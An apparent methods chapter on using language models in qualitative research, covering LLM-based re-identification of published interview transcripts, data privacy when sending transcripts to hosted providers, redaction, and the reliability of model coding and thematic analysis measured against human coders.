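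In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) screened the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned a publication. Using widely available models with web search, she linked six of the 24 to a specific publication, for less than 50 cents per attempt. Some of these publications were theses with a single author, which identifies the interviewee, while a paper with several authors only narrows the possibilities to those authors. Li checked the matches closely against the publications, but no participant confirmed them.

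A separate team, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), reached a similar result in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They selected 33 of the scientists and judged that they had identified nine correctly and two wrongly, though they too could not be sure. Wen and Li later went through all 1,250 interviews and reported 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. Scientists are easier to trace than most people because they publish their work, but research interviews often last an hour, which leaves more details to match.

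Being identified could hurt these participants. Li notes that some of them doubted their own skills, criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. Matching a transcript to the wrong person could also harm someone who never gave an interview.

Li asked Anthropic to withdraw the dataset, at least for a time, and to ask the participants for consent again. The company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A spokesperson added in Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* that the company follows rigorous de-identification protocols in research where people expect anonymity. Li points out that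 the interviewer had told the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". This is strictly compatible with publishing the transcripts, but many people would hear it as a promise that nobody could find out who they were.

Researchers who share interviews should say in the consent form that a transcript without names may still identify someone. It also makes sense to wait until after the interview to ask for permission to share it, when participants know what they have said. Li notes that the risk of identification grows after release because people publish more and models improve.

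### Sending raw transcripts to an outside company

Using a company's model to remove names from a transcript requires sending the company those names, which defeats the purpose if de-identification is meant to keep them from outsiders. *Exploring the application of large language models in coding the experiencing scale*, a study of psychotherapy transcripts, notes that ChatGPT's provider may store what users enter for up to 30 days and may disclose it if it receives a legal request.

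Some providers offer contracts under which they keep no copy of the text once the model has replied. Such a contract shortens the time the text is exposed and gives the university someone to hold responsible, but the text still goes to an outside provider that the researcher has to trust. Zhang and colleagues sent their transcripts to Gemini through a secure university gateway under a formal data use agreement, but they still treated Gemini as a point of comparison rather than a system they would recommend.

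The alternative is to run the model locally, which the UK Data Service calls crucial for any tool that processes such text. The psychotherapy study *Development and validation of large language model rating scales* ran its transcription and analysis on the university's own servers, with ethics committee approval and the patients' written consent. *A study protocol for assessing the effects of intangible cultural heritage experiences*, which covers interviews in four languages, rules out cloud models, partly to comply with European data protection law. Child Trends, a research organisation, cautions that small open models may perform worse and that large ones need a lot of computing power. Burkin's results with one graphics card seem to weaken this objection for standard identifiers.

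Removing names locally before sending a transcript to a hosted model is a reasonable compromise for material that is not very sensitive. But under European law, as Krčo and colleagues explain, a transcript with only the direct identifiers removed is still personal data, so the researcher needs a legal basis for sending it. They add that recent British guidance on testing whether data is anonymous requires researchers to consider what language models could do with the data.

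Whether to remove identifying details also depends on what participants agreed to. UCSB Library's *Handling and Sharing Qualitative Data Responsibly and Effectively* starts from that agreement and notes that some people, such as those who give oral histories, are happy to appear under their own names. The agreement can also rule out a hosted model. A participant who signed a form saying that only the research team would hear the recording did not agree to a copy on a company's server. Ethics boards approve a particular plan for the data, so a team that decides mid-project to use a hosted model should go back to the board, and perhaps to the participants. GUIDE-LLM, a reporting checklist for research with language models, includes an item on personal data.

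### What redaction does to meaning

The words "only" and "island" identify the nurse. Without them, her sentence reads "I'm a dialysis nurse", which thousands of people could have said. Removing them makes her much harder to identify, but it also hides the fact that nobody can cover for her, which was the best reason to read "Well, some Sundays" as a complaint. A coder who reads "I'm a dialysis nurse" will probably assume that she has many colleagues and is content with her job.

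A smooth rewrite can do more damage than a cut, because a reader who sees "[detail removed]" at least knows that something is missing. In one example from Adeseye and colleagues, "Only I and the senior developer were allowed to test the prototype game" becomes "A limited number of staff were selected to test the pilot system." The new version drops the speaker, turns two people into a group of unknown size, and makes a restriction sound more like an honour. The same kind of rewrite would add colleagues the nurse does not have.

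Adeseye and colleagues report that thematic coding before and after anonymisation agreed more than 92 per cent of the time. That is reassuring for common topics, but an average can hide serious damage to a few passages. The damage is likely to be worst for people in unusual positions, because the details that identify them also explain what they say.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, measured this more directly. They took 53 of the Anthropic interviews that they had already traced to a person or a small group, removed identifying details in several ways, and had three models try to trace them again. After Presidio removed the names, the models still traced between 26 and 40 of the 53. After a model rewrote the interviews using a single prompt, the three models traced between 11 and 33. The team's own method, which first looks for the details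 that make each person traceable, reduced this to between zero and seven.

After that treatment, another model could still recover at least 96 per cent of the facts about what participants had said, but only 72 to 76 per cent of the pairs that joined such a fact to one about the speaker's background. Losing some of those links would matter little in a study that only counts topics, but it would be a problem for the island study, because its argument is that the nurse's situation explains her answer. The method also used a model with web access to find the risky details, so a researcher who wants to keep the raw text in-house could not use it unchanged.

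A better version of the nurse's sentence might be "I'm the only specialist nurse in a remote community." This still shows her isolation and hides the island, but it omits that her patients need treatment several times a week. Her manager may still recognise her, so the researcher could show her the sentence and ask whether she is comfortable with it.

Where possible, the team should code the full transcript before redacting it, so that the missing details affect later readers but not the analysis. This is a strong argument for coding with a local model, because a team using a hosted model may have to redact first.

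### Controlled access and open release

If transcripts are released openly, anyone can download them, and nobody can recall the copies. An archive with controlled access gives them only to approved researchers who accept conditions, such as a ban on trying to identify participants. The nursing notes that Burkin used are restricted in this way, even though the identifiers in them are fake. He observes that such access agreements often forbid sending the notes to hosted models.

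Openly released transcripts are free to read and let critics check a study without asking permission. James DuBois, who led the development of De-ID, argues in the ICPSR article that qualitative researchers control how a story is told, and that sharing the full data can correct their bias. But a transcript that is safe enough for anyone to download may have lost the passages a critic would want to check. For example, an auditor who sees only "I'm a dialysis nurse" can't judge whether "ironic complaint" was a fair label.

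Controlled access lets the archive keep more of that context, because fewer people will see it and they have signed an agreement. It is slower, excludes some legitimate readers, and depends on people honouring the agreement. It is still usually the better choice for detailed interviews with people in unusual positions, and the archive can offer everyone else a more heavily redacted version or a few approved quotations. Wen and Li were similarly cautious with their artificial interviews. They have not released the transcripts or the answers, but are building a service that will let other researchers run tests on them under controlled access.

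## Applying a fixed set of codes

Deductive coding is probably the easiest part of the analysis to hand over to a model, once a team is willing to show it the transcript. The researchers have already fixed the codes and written the rules, so the remaining work is to apply them to every page. Deductive coding is also the easiest part to test, because the team can compare the model's codes with those of people who coded the same pages.

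### From codebook to coded transcript

Suppose the island team has forty interviews and a codebook that includes "satisfaction with the rota" and "ironic complaint". The team first cuts each transcript into segments, which can be sentences, speaking turns or blocks of a few hundred words. A model that receives one sentence at a time will code "The new rota is wonderful" as satisfaction and will have no context for interpreting "Well, some Sundays". The nurse's whole turn, together with the interviewer's question before it, is a better segment.

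Next, the team puts the codebook in the prompt. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) recommends giving human and machine coders definitions, examples, boundary cases, the kinds of evidence that count, and a way to record uncertainty. The entry for "ironic complaint" might tell the model to apply the code when a speaker praises something and then partly retracts the praise. It could also include one passage that qualifies and one that narrowly fails, and allow the answer "unclear".

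The researcher then prompts the model for a code and the words that support it. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how chatbots behave when users pressure them, six models coded the conversations and had to supply a verbatim quotation for every code. A simple program can catch invented quotations by checking that each one occurs in the transcript, but it cannot check whether the code fits. For example, a model can support the code "satisfaction" with "The new rota is wonderful", and the quotation will pass the check even if the nurse was being sarcastic. Experts who rated model-made codes for *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025) noticed that a strong justification sometimes hid a weak code.

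Finally, the team collects the answers in a table, with a row for each decision. Researchers may repeat these steps several times before running the model on the full set. For *Examining Increased Ritalin and Adderall Use Among Low-Income People Who Use Drugs*, the lead researcher had Claude Sonnet 4.6 code one sample transcript and corrected it over several rounds, explaining, for instance, that some codes applied only to current use and others only to first use. The researcher then tried a second transcript and had the model code the rest one by one. Two transcripts, one of which shaped the prompts, give little evidence of how well a model will code the others.

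### Cohen's kappa

Researchers usually check a model's coding by having people code some of the same segments and counting how often the people and the model agree. Raw agreement is misleading when a code is rare. If a human and a model each apply "ironic complaint" to ten of 100 segments, but only five of those segments are the same, they agree on 90% of the segments even though the model applied the code to only half of the segments where the human did.

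| | Model applies the code | Model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human applies the code | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Human does not | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 segments, but on 85 of those they agree only that there is nothing to code. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the agreement the human and the model would reach if each applied the code to ten of the 100 segments at random. Both would apply it to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of segments and both would withhold it from 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent, so expected agreement is 82 per cent. Raw agreement is 90 per cent, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. If the code were common, so that each applied it to 50 segments and they coincided on 45, raw agreement would still be 90 per cent, but expected agreement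 would fall to 50 per cent and κ would be 0.80. A model that never applied the rare code would also agree with the human on 90 segments, but its κ would be zero.

Researchers call a κ above 0.60 "substantial", and some teams insist on 0.70, but these thresholds are only conventions. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when codes are very rare. In *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, humans and models alike agreed with an expert panel about 93 per cent of the time but had a κ of 0.34. Some researchers therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which drops less for rare codes. In the example earlier in this section, the same table gives a κ of 0.44 and an AC1 of 0.88, so it is most useful to show readers the table itself.

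Both coders also have to judge the same segments. People tend to mark the passages that strike them, while software codes everything. *Integrating Large Language Models into Qualitative Methods in Health Services Research* uses a modified κ for this reason, and warns that its figure may not be comparable with the usual κ.

### What changes the result

Longer segments give a model more context, but also more detail that it can overlook. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) reports that ChatGPT more readily found the right class for legal summaries of a few sentences, and that it tended to choose the broadest category without firm guidance. The paper recommends splitting the data into units of meaning and keeping batches small. Splitting the data has the largest effect when the model also creates the codes. In *Can LLMs Understand the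 Impact of Trauma?* (2026), a study of interviews with survivors of gun violence, the number of codes ranged from 98 with whole interviews to 16,000 with paired chunks.

Definitions help, but models do not always follow them. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four small open models classify news reports of political events. Their codebook distinguishes between announcing a hunger strike (a threat), staging it (a protest) and ending it (a concession). Given only the names of the codes, the models averaged 0.457 on macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall and weights all codes equally. Given definitions, examples and rules for hard cases as well, they averaged 0.633. But when the researchers reversed the order of the codebook entries and changed nothing else, 21 per cent of the answers changed.

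Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, swapped the definitions of codes while leaving the code names in place. Mistral-7B, a small open model, followed the new definitions in only 3 to 13 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, and gave the original label in 21 to 56 per cent. Halterman and Keith had warned in *Codebook LLMs* (2024) that a model may code for the general idea behind a word instead of the concept that the researcher defined. If the island team defines "satisfaction" as praise that the speaker does not withdraw, a model may still go by the word's ordinary meaning. Larger models probably follow definitions better. A team can check whether its model does so by swapping two of its own definitions and rerunning the model on a few pages.

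Sometimes the codebook is at fault. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, discuss a published codebook for statements about European summits. Its original coders, after several rounds of training, reached 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement. Independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. The original coders had presumably made many decisions in meetings that they never wrote down, and a model given only the codebook would lack those decisions too. Tai and Li read each disputed document to decide whether the model, the codebook or the human label was wrong. When they rewrote only the defective codebook entries, the errors they had diagnosed became less common in documents they had set aside.

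Worked examples strongly influence a model's answers, and a model that copies their labels well will also copy any mistakes in them. Mishra and colleagues found that changing the labels on the examples changed the answers. On the two tasks where examples similar to the new text helped most, choosing the most common label among those examples, without a language model, produced 74 to 93 per cent of the gain.

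Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, tested several of these choices separately. GPT-4.1 scored 60 interviews with mathematics teachers on four themes, each from 0 to 2. A first-draft prompt reached a κ of 0.43 against two experts' consensus, and a prompt refined on other transcripts reached 0.49. Asking the model to reason in four steps raised κ to 0.60 with the refined prompt but lowered it to 0.36 with the draft, so elaborate reasoning did not make up for unclear instructions. Running the refined prompt ten times and taking the majority answer added almost nothing more (0.61), though it did show which decisions varied between runs. Even the best setting matched the experts on all four themes in fewer than half of the interviews.

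Results can depend heavily on the choice of model. *Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs* (Dunivin, 2024) found that GPT-4 reached a κ of at least 0.6 on eight of nine codes, while GPT-3.5 fell short of human coding.

### Medical students and bereaved relatives

In *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research*, DeRegnaucourt, Jennings and colleagues (2026) examined a model's errors one by one. The data came from an hour-long discussion among four medical students about teaching software that simulates patients. Three human coders wrote a codebook of 49 codes, which GPT-4o then applied to the discussion's 48 speaking turns. Because the model skipped things when given too much to do at once, the researchers asked it about each code for each turn separately, for a total of 2,352 decisions.

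GPT-4o agreed with the humans 96 per cent of the time, but a model that applied no codes would have agreed 95 per cent of the time. κ averaged 0.71 and was above 0.60 for 33 of the 49 codes. GPT-4o made 94 of the 122 code assignments that the humans had made and added 57 others, so more than a third of its assignments did not match the humans'.

GPT-4o failed to apply "history taking" even to a turn that contained the words "being able to practice that history-taking". Other misses came from splitting the talk into turns. One student's story about her encounter with a simulated patient ending early continued into a second excerpt, and GPT-4o coded only the first. Giving it the surrounding text did not fully fix such problems. GPT-4o also treated features that students wished for as things they had experienced, and sometimes applied a code while giving a reason not to.

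The study used only one transcript, and the humans had built the codebook from it, which may have made the model's results look better. The model workflow took 65 hours to build, compared with 34 hours for the human analysis, though applying the workflow to a second transcript should take far less time.

Balt, Salmi and colleagues (2025), in *Deductively coding psychosocial autopsy interview data*, worked with harder material, 38 Dutch interviews of about two hours each with people who had lost someone to suicide. They ran Llama 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on a server without sending the data outside. In the first test, they gave it fragments that researchers had already extracted, half of which had the code in question, and asked whether the code was present. Accuracy averaged 84 per cent and κ 0.68 across codes, with rare, easy codes weighted the same as common, hard ones.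 Over all 6,874 decisions, accuracy was 78 per cent, and most errors were false positives. The model wrongly accepted 35 per cent of the fragments without the code and missed 9 per cent of those with it.

The second test used whole interviews, since real transcripts do not come divided into fragments. The team moved a 300-word window through each interview and kept the sentences that the model accepted in most of the windows containing them. When scored only on whether a code occurred anywhere in the interview, the model was right 67 per cent of the time. Marking every code as present in every interview would have scored 65 per cent. This result is much less encouraging than that of the first test, and it is more relevant to anyone with whole interviews to code.

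The model also summarised its findings under each code. Two researchers rated about 80 per cent of the summaries adequate or good, and the team found invented content in at least 16 of the 1,254 summaries, or 1.3 per cent. This rate does not measure how often the model applied the wrong code. The model finished in 8 days and the researchers in about 4 months, but the researchers were also doing other work. The model took about five hours per interview, an hour more than a person.

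### A blind comparison with newer models

Both studies used models that are now old. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, along with GPT-4o and the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The test used 2,560 messages from educators' conversations with an AI assistant. These were shorter than interviews and lacked their spoken tone, but the codebook was large, with 72 codes. Three trained people also coded the messages.

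The models agreed with human coders less than the humans agreed with each other, so a team judging by agreement alone would have kept the human coders. The researchers measured agreement by dividing the number of codes that both coders gave a message by the number that either gave. This averaged 0.52 for two humans and 0.30 for a human and a model.

Liu and colleagues then showed pairs of code sets to an education researcher who did not know where each had come from. When the expert had a preference between a human's set and a model's, she or he chose the human's 51.5 per cent of the time and the model's 48.5 per cent, which is no real difference. The expert chose Opus over the human in 59 per cent of cases and GPT-4o over the human in 40 per cent. Only one expert judged the sets, and another might have preferred the human coders' work. Still, the gap between Opus and GPT-4o is a good reason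 not to assume that the medical students' error rates apply to current models.

### Concrete codes and codes that need context

The tests give fairly consistent results on which codes a model can handle. Llama 3 matched Balt and colleagues perfectly on whether the person had travelled by car, though on only 24 fragments, while κ for behaviour in the last months was 0.24. In the educators' messages, models came closest to humans on "Grading", where the wording usually names the task, and did worst where the teacher left the purpose unstated. For "Tiered Scaffolding", which means adjusting support to pupils' levels, the expert endorsed 86 per cent of the humans' disputed uses and 27 per cent of the models'. Models can also overuse leftover categories. Llama 3 found "other" means of travel in all 38 interviews, while the researchers found them in three.

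Irony is hard to code because its literal meaning suggests the wrong code. Gierbolini-Rivera, Franco Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research*, reviewed 42 studies. Of the six that had used models to get an overview of the data, four reported output that missed irony, emotional tone or context. Llama 3 made a similar mistake when a relative explained that a young man had only pretended to have school that day. Its summary described him as going to school.

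Neither a person nor a model can code a pause that the transcript omits. A participant may also avoid a subject, and no single segment will show it. For example, a nurse might talk about the rota for an hour and never mention the manager who drew it up. Balt and colleagues found the same limit with the code "last contact". The model accepted a remark about the last time someone saw the person at work, because the relative described a later meeting outside the text the model was given. Newer models can take in a whole interview at once, so this weakness should shrink. However, codes that depend on the previous turn may be harder than they seem. In *What do you say?* (2025), GPT-4o fell short of a κ of 0.7 on four codes, including "follow-up" and "redirect", and the team had a person code those instead.

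Local knowledge helps a model only if somebody writes it down. The nurse already had every second Sunday off under the old rota, and if the transcript or the prompt includes that fact, a strong model may well interpret "some Sundays" as a complaint. But somebody on the team, usually a person who has spent time on the island, has to realise that the fact matters.

### Agreement and validity

A high κ is evidence of consistency, not validity, because a model and a human can share a misreading, as two human coders can. Liu and colleagues found apparent cases of this among human coders, who agreed with each other about as well as usual on "ELA Skills Development" (English language arts). Yet in disputed cases the expert endorsed that code 61 per cent of the time when a model had applied it and 30 per cent when a human had. The humans had apparently learned together to use it too sparingly. Tuning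 a model to match them would have raised κ but, in the expert's judgement, made the coding worse.

The human standard can also be poor for social reasons. In *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research*, Halpin (2025) describes a team of his own in which coders would give way on one segment to win support on another. Junior members may also follow senior ones. Consensus reached in these ways looks the same in the data file as any other.

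Defenders of models reply, with some reason, that human coders disagree and tire. In *A Qualitative Review of Community Health Workers’ Training, Supervision, and Service Delivery*, κ between human coders ranged from 0.29 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.59, before they met to settle their differences. Dou, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Applying the Vertically Integrated Project Model to Youth-Inclusive Social Media Coding*, report values from 0.30 to 0.63 for pairs coding short videos about nicotine pouches, and their coders felt their readings had drifted from round to round. Careful teams plan for this. The protocol for *The Digital Information Environment of Lung Cancer and Lung Cancer Screening* has a second coder recheck a sample after every 100 posts, and the one for *Improving quality of care through improved audit and feedback* treats quotations that grow longer as a possible sign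 of fatigue. A model does not get tired, and DeRegnaucourt and colleagues think GPT-4o may be better than people at confirming, page after page, that a code is absent.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats human codes as the truth. It also makes low agreement between a model and human coders less damning. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) found that models agreed with people least on texts where people disagreed among themselves. But neither the reply nor this finding makes the model's codes valid. Human coders who disagree can go back to the passage, and sometimes they change their minds. DeRegnaucourt's coders reread turns that GPT-4o had labelled "excitement" and noticed an excited tone in many that they had passed over.

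A model's mistakes are more consistent. When Liu and colleagues ran four of their models twice, each model's two runs agreed with a κ of at least 0.87. A model that misreads the nurse will therefore probably misread everyone who talks as she does, and if those people differ from the other participants, the error will be non-random. Adding a second model is a weak check, because the models mostly agreed with one another more than with the humans. None of the five models produced about a third of the codes that the humans applied, so a team that compared only models would never have seen those codes.

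## Finding themes in the data

In deductive coding, a team can check the model against a list of codes that people wrote. In inductive analysis, the model proposes the codes and builds the themes, so its output does not show which ideas it left out. A researcher who has not read the interviews closely will find it hard to tell whether the themes cover what participants said.

### What the model receives at each stage

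Teams usually split the work into steps. Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues (2025) describe a typical sequence in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis*, which they presented at a workshop of 25 software engineering researchers. Researchers first read the interviews, then give the model excerpts, a description of the study and criteria for a good code. The model returns a table of quotations, codes and short justifications. In one example, GPT-4 coded an engineer's remark about a manager, "She had false empathy, it wasn't genuine," as "Recognition of false empathy". After the researchers correct the codes, the model groups them into candidate themes and merges those that mean nearly the same thing.

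During open coding the model works from the participant's own words, and the team decides how much of the interview it gets at once. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026) gave the small model Mistral 7B two consecutive question-and-answer pairs at a time from Danish interviews about family life, because longer segments seemed to make its output less stable. A model working this way would code the island nurse's answer about her rota without seeing anything she said twenty minutes later. In *Multimodule Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration Pipeline for Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Analysis*, Bai and Finkelstein (2026) mostly gave the model one whole interview per conversation. They asked for as many relevant codes as possible, each with a short name, a description of about 80 words and the number of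 the interview question it came from.

After open coding, the model often no longer sees the transcripts. Bai and Finkelstein gave their model only the names and descriptions of codes to merge, then only the merged names and descriptions to group into themes. They also required it to put every code into exactly one theme. Jeldtoft and Yousef kept the original segment beside each code when assigning it to a theme, but their model drafted its first themes from a random batch of 12 codes, because other batch sizes led it to invent content. It then sorted the remaining codes one at a time, and drafted more themes only when 20 codes had not fitted any existing theme.

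Suppose a model codes the nurse's answer as "More family time on Sundays" and mentions her hesitation in the code's description. The merging step combines this code with nine others about childcare and free evenings under "Better work–life balance", and the new description omits the hesitation. The theme step turns the merged code into "Benefits of the new rota". When the researcher asks for an illustration, the model supplies "The new rota is wonderful." Each step makes sense given its input, but if the nurse was complaining, the theme is wrong about her, and the researcher could not have corrected it using the merged codebook.

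Researchers can take over again at the end by choosing the final themes. For *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro code each response, merge the codes into 16 and propose themes. They ran the last step several times, at a higher temperature, and chose among the alternatives, although all of these were arrangements of the same 16 codes.

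### How much the merging removes

Bai and Finkelstein measured this loss more directly than anyone else, using 48 interviews with patients about home exercise systems. They had three datasets, one for each of the patients' three conditions. In February and March 2026, they tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 with five workflows. The table gives the results for 17 patients with interstitial lung disease. Human analysts had developed 169 codes and 7 themes from those patients' interviews.

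| Workflow | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews coded singly, codes not merged | 185 codes, 11 themes | 314 codes, 12 themes | 395 codes, 23 themes |
| Codes merged once, in four groups | 43 codes, 7 themes | 114 codes, 9 themes | 208 codes, 27 themes |
| Codes merged a second time | 15 codes, 6 themes | 64 codes, 17 themes | 129 codes, 15 themes |
| All codes merged in one step | 10 codes, 4 themes | 28 codes, 9 themes | 153 codes, 17 themes |
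| All interviews coded together | 10 codes, 3 themes | 24 codes, 7 themes | 60 codes, 12 themes |

Gemini returned about ten codes per conversation whether it received one interview or all seventeen, and GPT-5.2 usually returned about 25. Opus returned more codes when it was given more text. One patient's unusual difficulty is unlikely to appear in a list of ten codes for seventeen people. The limit may come more from the products than from the models, since the researchers used the ordinary web interfaces and Gemini lacked the extended reasoning mode that the other two had. They also ran each combination only once.

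Bai and Finkelstein compared the models' themes with the human ones using cosine similarity. A program turns each theme's description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. Average scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.89 for Opus, 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5.2 and 0.84 to 0.87 for Gemini.

Even quite different themes score highly on this scale, so these scores are less impressive than they look. In the paper's example, a theme about learning to use the equipment scored 0.75 against a human theme about monitoring one's heart rate. Gemini's best result for the lung disease interviews, 0.866, came from the workflow that produced only three themes. Three broad themes can resemble all seven human ones to some degree while leaving out most of what distinguishes the seven from one another. The scores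 may fairly rank the models by resemblance to the human analysis, but readers can learn little from them about what the models left out.

### Comparisons with human analysts

Hill and colleagues made a more careful comparison in *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*. They used the transcript of one focus group from July 2025, in which seven people with long-term health conditions spent about two hours discussing a proposed AI tool to support physical activity. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT (a set of prompts that makes ChatGPT work as a coder) each analysed the transcript. Two researchers also analysed it, without seeing the models' output or a reference analysis that a panel of three experts had prepared.

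The first task was deductive, with ten codes. The three models did about as well as the two researchers, and all passed the study's test of being no worse than people. But the researchers found only 34 per cent of the panel's code applications, and the models 30 per cent. The panel's coding may also reflect one person's reading more than it seems, because its second member reviewed the first member's coding instead of coding the data from scratch.

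In the inductive task, everyone made their own codes. The study then scored each analysis from 1 to 5 on how well it matched each of the panel's 14 codes. The table shows the averages and some of the codes on which the analyses differed.

| Panel's code | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet | QualiGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for flexibility and adaptation | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
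| Fragmented care | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Harm from generic advice | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Need for human and social interaction | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Mean of all 14 codes | 3.64 | 4.07 | 4.07 | 3.64 | 3.93 |

Hill and colleagues decided in advance that a model would pass if they could show that it scored less than half a point below the human average. Only ChatGPT-5 passed (p = 0.043). Claude and QualiGPT may still be no worse than people, since Claude's mean equals the first analyst's and 14 codes are too few for a sensitive test. Their scores on individual codes are more worrying than their means, because each scored 1 on a code that the panel had found in the discussion, while neither human scored below 2 on any code. The topic probably helped the models, since people have written a great deal about AI in health care. Hill and colleagues expect worse results on topics that are less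 common in training data.

In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, Montes and colleagues had experts choose between human and model codes without knowing which were which. The study used 15 interviews about the well-being of software engineers and models from 2025 or earlier. Four experts judged codes for 24 passages and preferred the model's in 58 of 95 choices, or 61 per cent. However, one expert chose the model's codes 20 times out of 23, while the other three chose them 38 times out of 72, or 53 per cent.

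The model also had some help from its prompt, the eighth version, which included a description of excellent coding based on Braun and Clarke's criteria, whereas the human codes came from an earlier study. Montes and colleagues suspect that polished wording explains part of the preference, since the experts often praised the model's codes as concise and clear. When the experts later rated a set of model codes on eight criteria, the lowest average, 2.59 out of 4, was for balancing surface and deeper meaning. This is partly because the researchers' prompt had asked for codes that stay with the surface meaning.

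### Topics in place of themes

Models often produce topic summaries when the researcher wants themes that make a claim. *Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses* has the clearest example. Researchers interviewed 17 Ugandan women recovering from surgery for fistula, an injury that often results from childbirth and can cause urine to leak. They analysed the translated interviews both themselves and with Versa, a secure university system running GPT-4o. Versa coded each interview in a separate chat and then condensed its 17 analyses into one.

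The two sets of codes were fairly similar, with 35 in common out of Versa's 39 and the researchers' 54. However, Versa's themes for the experience of fistula were "physical symptoms" and "emotional impact", which anyone could have written from the research question. The researchers' themes included "wearing a diaper or padding" and "self-hatred". These are also short labels, and a strict reader of Braun and Clarke might not accept them as themes, but they reflect something the women said. Giving Versa the researchers' codebook in a second run was not enough to produce better themes. Versa still produced "physical symptoms and impact" and "emotional distress", along with "coping mechanisms".

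One woman describes padding herself with cloths when she cannot afford diapers, drying them unwashed when she has no soap, and worrying when new neighbours arrive that they may smell the cloths. A model that groups codes by similar wording will tend to put the soap under money, the cloths under symptoms and the neighbours under stigma. The meaning of her account lies in how the three are connected, and putting them in separate groups loses that connection.

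Versa took about 2.5 hours and the researchers about 15, not counting another 59 hours the researchers spent applying their codes to the transcripts, a step Versa did not do. One of the human coders compared the two analyses knowing which was which, so the judgement that the human version had more depth needs some caution.

Other tests found the same tendency. Jeldtoft and Yousef report that their small model's codes covered about as much of the text as human coding, but that its themes were fewer and broader. In *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Tools With Human Coding*, Hutchinson, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 find themes in Australian news items and tweets about pandemic measures. They rated 13 of its 20 outputs proficient and 7 partly proficient, and described the outputs as coherent summaries that lacked insight into context.

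Better prompts and models can produce themes that are more than topic headings. The best-rated theme in Montes and colleagues' study, "The Team as a Protective Sanctuary", makes a claim about what colleagues do for an engineer under strain. The weakest of the nine, "Supportive Organizational Infrastructure and Leadership", was only a heading, and the experts wanted to merge it with another theme. The researchers had tried five combinations of models and sent the experts only the most promising set of themes, so a team that runs one model once should expect worse themes.

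### Rare voices and strong feelings

Merging codes favours topics that many people mention. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* how they built the codebook for teachers' messages discussed in the previous section. Claude models from 2024 proposed labels for 21,147 short exchanges, and researchers consolidated the labels into 67 codes. When three people applied the codebook to 2,560 other messages, they found it lacked five codes, including culturally responsive teaching and school district finance. The models were only part of the cause, because the researchers had removed or merged some rare codes themselves, and the 2,560 messages came from a later period in which teachers may have been using AI differently.

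A model's coding can also lose a participant's own words. Markelius, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations*, compared how Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a specialist in disability and education analysed interviews with 31 disabled students who had tried a robot and a voice assistant as sources of support. One student feared that robots might carry "sexism, racism, and ableism" (ableism is prejudice against disabled people). The specialist coded this as "Concern over ableism and other biases", and Claude as "Concern about AI bias and discrimination". Claude's code is accurate, but it drops "ableism", the word that matters most in a study of disabled students. This pair had the highest cosine similarity of any human and model codes in the study, so a team relying on that measure would have had no reason to look at it.

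The two analyses also sorted the students' remarks quite differently. Their agreement was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical grouping. Claude spread remarks about being in control, which the specialist had grouped under "power dynamics", over three themes. A second reflexive analyst might also have differed from the specialist, so low agreement does not make Claude's grouping wrong, and Markelius and colleagues had no second analyst to compare. But a reader of Claude's themes would not learn that control was a concern throughout the interviews.

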